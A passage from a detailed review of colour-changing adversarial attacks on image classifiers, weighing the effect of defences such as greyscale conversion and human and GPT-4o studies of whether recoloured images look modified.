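| Loss that separates classes | 56.0% | 89.6% | 100% |
| The same loss with adversarial training | 50.0% | 96.6% | 99.9% |

The defences nearly halved the success rate of the pixel-bounded attack but did not reduce ColorFool's, and the hue-saturation attack became more effective. The adversarial examples used in training were pixel-bounded, and Hosseini and Poovendran had already found that training on such examples gives little protection against a change of hue. The two colour attacks also use only the classifier's final label and no gradients, so gradient masking cannot stop them. Gradient masking makes some defences appear strong by making gradients uninformative, and Mahmood and Rathbun describe it as a source of false claims of security.

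Bhattad and colleagues made cAdv images using an ordinary ResNet50 and tested them on an adversarially trained ResNet152. With the default of four clusters, 12.5% of the images fooled it. An ordinary ResNet152 was fooled only slightly more often, at 14.1%, so colours fitted to the ResNet50 rarely fool the ResNet152 even without a defence. The test did not measure how well cAdv works when it uses the defended network's own gradients. Its success rate would then probably be far above 12.5%, since it succeeds almost every time on undefended networks.

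The ColorFool test therefore measures whether the search can find a recolouring that fools the classifier, while the cAdv test measures whether a recolouring made for another network also fools it. Mahmood and Rathbun object to comparing attacks across such different conditions, and develop a framework for deciding when success rates from different papers are comparable.

A better comparison for cAdv is a test in which ColorFool's images were also made to fool an ordinary ResNet50. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* reports that over 50% of these images also fooled an adversarially trained ResNet50. Some of them may be photographs that the two networks would have labelled differently without any attack. Such disagreements probably account for less than 20 points, because DeepFool's nearly invisible changes succeeded less than 20% of the time on the same adversarially trained network.

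Yuan and colleagues ran all the attacks against several adversarially trained networks, again with images made using Inception-v3. One of these networks, a ResNeXt with extra layers for removing noise from its internal features, mislabelled 19.8% of the unaltered photographs. Natural Color Fool raised this error rate by 40.3 percentage points, compared with 40.2 on an ordinary ResNet-50. cAdv added 13.3 points on both networks, and ColorFool added 26.5 on the defended network and 17.8 on the ordinary one. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in design as well as training, but it gives no sign that the defence helps against recolouring.

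Two other adversarially trained networks held up better. Natural Color Fool reached 32.6% and 26.9% on them, compared with clean errors of 7.7% and 4.2%. Both networks belong to the Inception family, so separating the effect of the training from that of the design would require testing a similar network without adversarial training.

### Converting the picture to greyscale

The most direct defence against a change of colour is to remove the colour. In the tests on VGG-19, greyscale conversion was the only filter that greatly weakened the strongest attacks. The table shows how many percentage points each attack added to the clean error, and what it does to lightness:

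| Attack | In colour | In greyscale | Effect on lightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| cAdv | 12.0 | 1.1 | Fixed, with little clipping |
| ColorFool | 20.4 | 4.4 | Fixed, except where colours are clipped |
| Adversarial Colour Enhancement | 12.7 | 4.1 | Can change |
| Hue-saturation | 34.4 | 6.9 | Can change |
| Natural Color Fool | 46.3 | 11.2 | Can change |

VGG-19 mislabelled 27.8% of cAdv's images in greyscale, compared with 26.7% of the unaltered photographs. With 1,000 photographs, a difference this small could be chance. A small difference is also expected because cAdv keeps the original lightness, so its images should look almost like the originals in greyscale.

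ColorFool keeps lightness fixed as well, but the error on its images was 31.1%. Clipping probably explains part of the difference. The conversion itself may contribute too. A common formula for the grey value is:

0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

Pure red, (255, 0, 0), and a medium grey, (127, 127, 127), have almost the same lightness in Lab, but the greyscale formula gives the red 76 and the grey 127. Recolouring a grey wall pure red would therefore darken it in the greyscale picture even though L barely changes.

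The remaining three attacks can change lightness directly. The hue-saturation attack can turn yellow into blue, which lowers the grey value from 226 to 29. Natural Color Fool stretches and shifts lightness along with colour, and it kept the largest effect, at 37.9%. ReColorAdv added 8.5 points in colour and still added 7.7 in greyscale. But greyscale removed at least two thirds of the added error for all five attacks in the table, so most of their effect on VGG-19 came from colour.

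Converting images to greyscale raises VGG-19's error on unattacked photographs by 15.3 percentage points, from 11.4% to 26.7%. It lowers the error on Natural Color Fool's images by 19.8 points, so against that attack it reduces the total number of errors only if more than about 44% of all incoming pictures are attacked. For ColorFool the share would have to exceed about 96%. Against cAdv and Adversarial Colour Enhancement, greyscale increases total errors whatever the share, because VGG-19 makes more errors on their transferred images in greyscale than in colour.

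Converting images to greyscale would be more useful against an attacker with direct access to VGG-19, because that attacker's coloured images would otherwise fool it nearly every time. A network trained on greyscale images would also probably lose less accuracy than VGG-19, which was trained on colour images. Training on randomly recoloured images may be a better compromise, since it lowered the accuracy of Hosseini and Poovendran's network on unaltered images by only a few points, though those images were much smaller.

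An attacker who expects greyscale conversion can change lightness instead of colour. *ALA* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) adjusts only the L channel, so the conversion would leave nearly all of its changes in the picture. It uses a curve much like the one in Adversarial Colour Enhancement. The first version required the curve to keep rising, so that lighter pixels stayed lighter, and its success rate was about 10% below that of other white-box unrestricted attacks. Letting the curve fall in places and starting it from random shapes made the attack considerably stronger. Huang and colleagues argue that people accept unusual light more readily than unusual colours, because real scenes can have many light sources.

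### Older scores and newer models

The scores in the common test are now dated. Yuan and colleagues published them in 2022 for ImageNet classifiers from about 2014 to 2021. Newer networks can be considerably harder to fool, as Agarla and Cavallaro found when they ran ColorFool on ConvNeXt-L.

Models trained on images and text together may depend less on colour. In tests by Burgert and colleagues, CLIP lost hardly any accuracy on greyscale images, but it might still be fooled by deliberately misleading colours. Testing this would require running the recolouring search on CLIP itself, as well as showing it recoloured images made to fool older networks.

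## Whether people notice the recolouring

Papers on recolouring attacks often call their images "natural" or "imperceptible". This can mean that a picture looks real, that it does not look altered, or that people still name the object correctly. The same picture can do well on one of these and badly on another:

| Picture | Does it look real? | Does it look altered? | Do people name it correctly? |
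|---|---|---|---|
| A street with a warm photo filter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A violet frog | No | Yes | Yes |
| A lemon slice convincingly recoloured as an orange slice | Yes | No | No |

To avoid suspicion, an attacker needs a picture that looks real and unaltered. The picture counts as an adversarial example only if people still give it the original label.

### Three seconds to find the real photograph

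In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad and colleagues tested cAdv's images on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers saw an adversarial image and an unaltered one together for three seconds, then had up to five minutes to choose the realistic one. The researchers used 200 adversarial images and their originals for each attack, made 600 pairs, and had at least ten people judge each pair. They limited each worker to five rounds and ignored anyone who finished in under 30 seconds. In total, 598 workers completed at least one round.

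An attack's score is the share of appearances in which workers chose its image as the realistic one. A score of 0.5 means no preference. For comparison, the researchers also tested an iterative pixel-bounded attack, first with small changes and then with much larger ones:

| Attack | Score | Average largest change, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-bounded, small changes | about 0.50 | 13 |
| cAdv, hints in 1 cluster | 0.427 | not given |
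| cAdv, hints in 2 clusters | 0.437 | 125 |
| cAdv, hints in 4 clusters (default) | 0.473 | 114 |
| cAdv, hints in 8 clusters | 0.476 | 108 |
| Pixel attack, enlarged | 0.355 | 54 |
| Pixel attack, enlarged further | 0.332 | 88 |

Bhattad and colleagues conclude that workers had a hard time telling cAdv's images from real ones, even though the colour changes were very large. The comparison with the enlarged pixel attack partly supports this, since people evidently accept a smooth change of colour more readily than strong noise. But the two attacks match only roughly in size. Measured across all pixels, the strongest noise changed the images about 1.7 times as much as the default cAdv did.

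The scores are easier to interpret if we suppose that a worker either recognises the unaltered picture or guesses at random. The share of pairs in which workers recognise it is then:

1 − 2 × score

This gives 5% for the default cAdv, 15% for cAdv with one cluster, and 34% for the strongest noise. The last figure is surprisingly low, because noise that changes some values by 88 levels is usually easy to see. Perhaps three seconds was too short to look at both pictures properly, or many workers paid little attention. Either way, people who miss two thirds of the very noisy images in this test will also miss many odd colours.

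Workers probably often compared two different photographs, which may have been a further problem. With pixel changes that hardly anyone could see, they chose the adversarial image 75% of the time when it showed a merganser (a kind of duck) and 27% of the time when it showed a photocopier. A liking for ducks could not have affected the choice if both pictures in a pair had shown the same duck. Pairing different photographs would also explain how 200 images produced 600 pairs. Choices based on the subject would tend to cancel out over the whole study and pull every score towards 0.5. For example, if workers chose by subject in half of the trials, the default cAdv's score of 0.473 would correspond to about 0.446 in the other half.

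The scores also look high compared with Zhang and colleagues' one-second test, in which the colorization network's ordinary output fooled people at most 30.0% of the time. cAdv's true-colour hints should make its pictures more realistic, but searching for colours that mislead a classifier is unlikely to, so the Mechanical Turk test was probably easier to pass.

Even so, the study was large enough to reveal small differences. With at least 6,000 judgements per attack, the standard error would be about 0.006 if the judgements were independent. The default cAdv's score is about four standard errors below 0.5, so workers probably did slightly better than chance. Bhattad and colleagues call the drop from 0.476 with eight clusters to 0.437 with two "not significant", but by the same calculation it is more than four standard errors. The real uncertainty is larger because the same people made many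 judgements and the same images were judged repeatedly.

This kind of forced-choice test can rank attacks by how real their images look at a glance, and its results suggest that cAdv images look more real when more clusters receive hints. It cannot show whether people would notice the recolouring if they looked for longer. A worker may also notice that a picture is oddly coloured and still choose it as the more real one because the other is blurred.

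Zhao and colleagues asked people which of two images was more acceptable to share. This measured acceptability rather than whether people noticed the recolouring, since they could choose an image that looked obviously filtered.

### What NIMA scores measure

The ColorFool and Natural Color Fool papers support their claims about natural colours with example images and scores from NIMA (neural image assessment), a network trained on people's ratings of photographs to predict how highly they would rate a new one. For ColorFool, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues used a version that scores images from 1 to 10 and was trained on AVA, a dataset for studying what people find attractive in photographs.

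These are their average scores for images made against ResNet50:

| Images | ImageNet | Places | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.23 | 5.02 | 4.91 |
| ColorFool | 5.24 | 5.22 | 5.04 |
| ColorFool without region rules | 5.24 | 5.24 | 5.05 |
| Hue-saturation | 4.80 | 5.05 | 5.01 |
| DeepFool | 4.93 | 4.95 | 4.88 |

On ImageNet, ColorFool's images get the same NIMA score with and without the region rules, so the score apparently does not reflect the colours that the researchers themselves call unrealistic.

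The scores for places are even harder to read as a measure of natural colour. Recolouring raises the average by 0.20, but this doesn't mean the altered pictures look more real than the originals. The network probably gives strong colours higher scores because people rated vivid photographs highly. DeepFool's changes are nearly invisible, yet its ImageNet images score 0.30 below the originals.

Image size may explain some of that gap. ColorFool edits photographs at their original size, while the other attacks probably ran on copies shrunk to fit the classifier, which may score lower. On CIFAR-10, where every original image is 32 pixels wide, DeepFool falls only 0.03 below the originals and the hue-saturation attack almost matches ColorFool. ColorFool's large lead over the hue-saturation attack on ImageNet may therefore be due to resolution as well as colour.

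Yuan and colleagues used two versions of NIMA, which they call technical and aesthetic:

| Images | Technical | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.033 | 4.457 |
| Hue-saturation | 4.924 | 4.326 |
| cAdv | 4.718 | 4.220 |
| ColorFool | 4.918 | 4.439 |
| Adversarial Colour Enhancement | 5.008 | 4.328 |
| Natural Color Fool | 4.939 | 4.360 |

They say the technical version was trained on AVA and the aesthetic version on another collection, TID2013. They may have swapped the two names, because the AVA paper describes AVA as a database for aesthetic analysis.

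Natural Color Fool ranks second among the attacks in both columns, with scores within 0.1 of those for the unaltered photographs. Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack does not harm perceived image quality. They may be right, but a picture can be attractive even when its colours have obviously been altered.

### A stricter test of whether images look modified

Fazlija and colleagues asked people directly whether images looked modified. They tested the hue-saturation attack, cAdv and Natural Color Fool, along with three attacks based on diffusion models. They did not test ColorFool or Adversarial Colour Enhancement.

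They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for online research, with a task called "How good are you at detecting modified images?" It took about 18 minutes, and the rate they settled on was £9 an hour. Participants had to be fluent in English and use a laptop or desktop computer. The researchers asked them to turn the screen to full brightness and switch off colour filters. Each participant then went through three stages:

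1. **Colour vision.** The participant identified the digits in five pictures made of coloured dots, one of which contained no digit. A single mistake meant exclusion.
2. **Instructions and practice.** The participant read what counted as a modified image, then picked out the modified picture in six pairs. Anyone who got fewer than five right could not continue. The researchers had made the practice examples with an ordinary photo editor, so participants did not learn to recognise a particular attack.
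3. **Rating.** The participant rated 106 images, one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Fifty were real photographs and fifty came from a single attack. The other six checked attention, either with heavily corrupted pictures or with written instructions to choose a certain answer. Failing two of these meant exclusion.

The colour-vision test removed 17 of the 128 people invited to the first experiment, although all of them had said they were not colour-blind. Some may have been careless, since many people never chose the option to say they saw no digit.

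Because the selection was random, participants did not necessarily see both versions of a photograph. They had to judge each picture without its original, like someone who came across it online.

#### When a difference is small enough

An ordinary significance test can provide evidence that two averages differ, but failing to find a difference does not prove that they are the same, because the study may have been too small. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which tests the assumption that the averages differ by more than a chosen margin, once in each direction. An attack passes only if both p-values are below 0.05. Their statistical model allowed for differences between participants and between images.

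The researchers set the margin at 0.2 points. If real photographs average 0.92, for example, the data must show that the average for attacked images lies between 0.72 and 1.12. They chose the margin by repeatedly drawing random groups of 50 participants from the first three experiments and measuring how much the average rating of real photographs varied. The margin therefore reflects variation between groups of raters, and there is no evidence that viewers become suspicious at a difference of exactly 0.2.

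The exact margin made no difference here:

| Attack | Participants | Success rate on the classifier | Attacked images | Real photographs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue-saturation | 74 | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 61 | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 61 | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

The differences were ten to fourteen times the margin. The three diffusion-based attacks also failed, with differences of 1.11 to 2.39 points. Each had 50 participants.

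For all six attacks, the data show that real photographs rated higher by more than the 0.2-point equivalence margin. The p-value for the hypothesis that the difference exceeds this margin was 1.000 to three decimal places, so a test in the opposite direction would give a p-value near zero. A failed equivalence test alone would not prove that people can tell the images apart.

The lowest possible rating is −2, so cAdv's average of −1.67 means that at most 11% of the ratings for its images were "probably real" or "definitely real". The limit is about 10% for Natural Color Fool and 31% for the hue-saturation attack. Participants were suspicious of the real photographs too, rating them only about 1 on average, which corresponds to "probably real".

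#### Why the simplest attack did best

The hue-saturation attack uses no information about natural colours, yet its images looked less modified than those of the other two colour attacks. Bhattad and colleagues had called such images unrealistic but did not include them in their own user study.

This ranking may be misleading, because participants rated only images that had fooled the classifier. The hue-saturation attack succeeded on about 420 of the 2,966 photographs and Natural Color Fool on about 2,730. A slight change may have been enough for many of those 420, while Natural Color Fool's set also includes many photographs on which the hue-saturation attack failed. A fairer comparison would use only the photographs on which all three attacks succeeded. Fazlija and colleagues have published the images and ratings, so others could make this comparison without recruiting new participants,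 though some images may have too few ratings.

The attacks also left different traces. The researchers describe the hue-saturation images as having subtler, greyish colours. cAdv mainly added distinctive patches of colour, and Natural Color Fool often put a very prominent colour over the whole image. These patterns fit how the two methods work, since cAdv uses local hints and Natural Color Fool uses a single colour map.

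### How much the result counts against the original claims

The later study's results contradict the impression given by cAdv's score of 0.473. Viewing time may explain part of the gap, since participants in the later study spent an average of about six seconds on each image, whereas the Mechanical Turk workers had three seconds to view two images. But the participants who finished faster tended to rate more accurately, so slow, careful inspection does not seem to have been necessary. Participants in the later study had also passed several checks and could join a leaderboard that rewarded correct ratings, so they probably tried harder than the Mechanical Turk workers.

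This study tested the attacks under harder conditions than the ones on which their designers had based their claims. Fazlija and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50, using photographs that it classified correctly with very high confidence. cAdv had reached a chosen wrong label on 99.8% of photographs with an ordinary ResNet-50, but here it produced any wrong label on only 30.8%. The hue-saturation attack's success rate fell from 88.9% in the ColorFool paper to 14.2%. Both attacks keep searching when the first colours fail, so resistant images are likely to end up with stronger changes. Fazlija and colleagues noticed more pronounced colours than in the original papers' examples. They suggest that the resistant classifier may have required larger changes, or that the original examples may have been chosen to show the attacks at their best.

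Adversarial training may not have caused the difficulty, since it gave little protection in Hosseini and Poovendran's tests. The choice of photographs may have mattered as much, because images the classifier labels with high confidence should be harder to attack. Repeating the test on the same photographs with an ordinary ResNet-50 would help to separate the two effects.

This reply is much weaker for Natural Color Fool, because the attack always completes its search and takes its colours from a fixed library. A more resistant classifier may change which version of an image the attack keeps, but it does not make the library's colours stronger. Images made against an ordinary ResNet-50 would therefore probably look about as modified as those made against a more resistant one.

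The instructions may also be open to objection. They told participants that filters count as modifications, as does unusual or unnatural colouring, even if it is consistent across the picture. Someone who takes the warm tint of a street scene for an ordinary filter should therefore rate the picture as modified, even if nothing about it seems suspicious, and the same would apply to a large share of the pictures on social media.

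The strength of this defence depends on what each paper claimed. It would be strong for Adversarial Colour Enhancement, whose designers expect people to accept a visible filter, but Fazlija and colleagues did not test that attack. It is partial for cAdv, because the user study in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* asked about realism, although the paper also calls the images imperceptible. It hardly helps Natural Color Fool, because Yuan and colleagues describe its images as "human-imperceptible", and Fazlija and colleagues tested something close to that claim. Their printed example also has a red colouring that they call unrealistic, so participants may have been reacting to more than the look of a filter.

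A third group of images, real photographs with ordinary phone filters, would be useful. If participants rated these about as low as Natural Color Fool's images, the low ratings would mostly mean that people can recognise a filter. If they rated the filtered photographs much higher, the attack's colours would have to be odd in a way that ordinary filters are not.

### Visible changes and transfer

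If larger colour changes transfer better, attackers may have to choose between fooling more classifiers and going unnoticed. The three colour attacks loosely fit this pattern, since Natural Color Fool transferred best in Yuan and colleagues' tests and received the lowest ratings here.

Within each attack, however, Fazlija and colleagues found almost no relation between how many classifiers an image fooled and its average human rating. They tested every rated image on four ordinary classifiers. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.060 for the hue-saturation attack, 0.076 for cAdv and −0.026 for Natural Color Fool. They conclude that fooling several models and fooling people are largely separate goals.

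The data may be too noisy to support that conclusion for Natural Color Fool. Its 61 participants gave 3,050 ratings for 1,839 images, fewer than two per image. Most of the ratings must have been near the bottom of the scale, and averages of one or two similar ratings can hide a real relation. The hue-saturation images had almost nine ratings each, but 92% of the images fooled none of the four classifiers, which leaves little variation to explain.

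### AI models and automatic measures as judges

A study of one attack costs about £215, so Fazlija and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o, which accepts images as well as text, could give a cheaper first estimate. They gave it much the same definitions and rating scale that they gave the participants, showed it one image at a time, and allowed it to reply only with a number. Rating all 2,966 images from an attack that never failed would have cost about $4.90 at mid-2025 prices.

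| Images | People's average | GPT-4o's average | GPT-4o ratings on the correct side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.87 | 1.81 | 95.8% |
| Hue-saturation | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | −1.50 | 94.7% |

GPT-4o ranked the three colour attacks in the same order as people did and was much more confident about real photographs, but it was far less reliable on some of the diffusion-based attacks. For AdvPP, which slightly sharpens edges and distorts parts of the background, only 29.5% of GPT-4o's ratings were on the correct side, and its average rating was 0.50, while people's was −0.52. A low rating from GPT-4o is therefore a useful warning about a colour attack, but a high rating does not prove that people see nothing wrong.

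The same approach could serve as a defence. GPT-4o gave negative ratings to about nine in ten recoloured images and positive ratings to at least 95.8% of real photographs. But the prompt included an instruction to treat filters as modifications, so GPT-4o would probably raise many more false alarms on a website full of filtered photographs.

Automatic measures of image quality matched people's ratings less well. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight such measures into one ranking, Natural Color Fool came first among the six attacks, although people had given it the lowest average rating. NIMA, which was not one of the eight, is similarly misleading in Yuan and colleagues' results, where Natural Color Fool scores better than cAdv and the hue-saturation attack in both columns.

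The number of images may explain part of the disagreement. One of the measures, the Fréchet distance, compares the overall statistics of a set of altered images with those of a set of real ones. It tends to be larger when a set is small. Natural Color Fool had the largest set of successful images, about 2,730, and the best distance, 147. AdvPP had the smallest, about 240, and the worst distance, 1,865. The hue-saturation attack, with about 420, had the second worst, 1,329. Comparing sets of equal size made from the same photographs would show whether Natural Color Fool's better score is due to its colours.

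The researchers tried fifteen measures that avoid this problem by comparing each altered image with its original, but these did not predict the ratings reliably either. The best overall, TOPIQ, had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.459 for the hue-saturation attack, 0.127 for Natural Color Fool and −0.057 for cAdv. The small number of ratings per image probably lowers these figures too.

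### Whether people still name the object correctly

Neither the Mechanical Turk workers nor the Prolific participants had to say what the pictures showed. A picture can get a low realism rating even if the object in it is easy to recognise, as with the violet frog.

Some indirect evidence suggests that people would usually recognise the objects. In the tests by Burgert and colleagues, people were almost as accurate on black-and-white photographs as on colour ones. This result should carry over to cAdv and ColorFool, which largely preserve the black-and-white picture, but less so to Natural Color Fool and the hue-saturation attack.

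Even for cAdv and ColorFool, the evidence has gaps. A wrong colour can suggest a wrong answer in a way that a grey picture does not. Burgert and colleagues also used only 16 broad categories, and someone who can easily tell that a grey picture shows a bird may still name the wrong species after an attack changes the colour of its plumage. The existing rating task could include a naming question with little extra work. Participants would need to name each object before judging its colours, so that suspicion about the colours did not influence the name.
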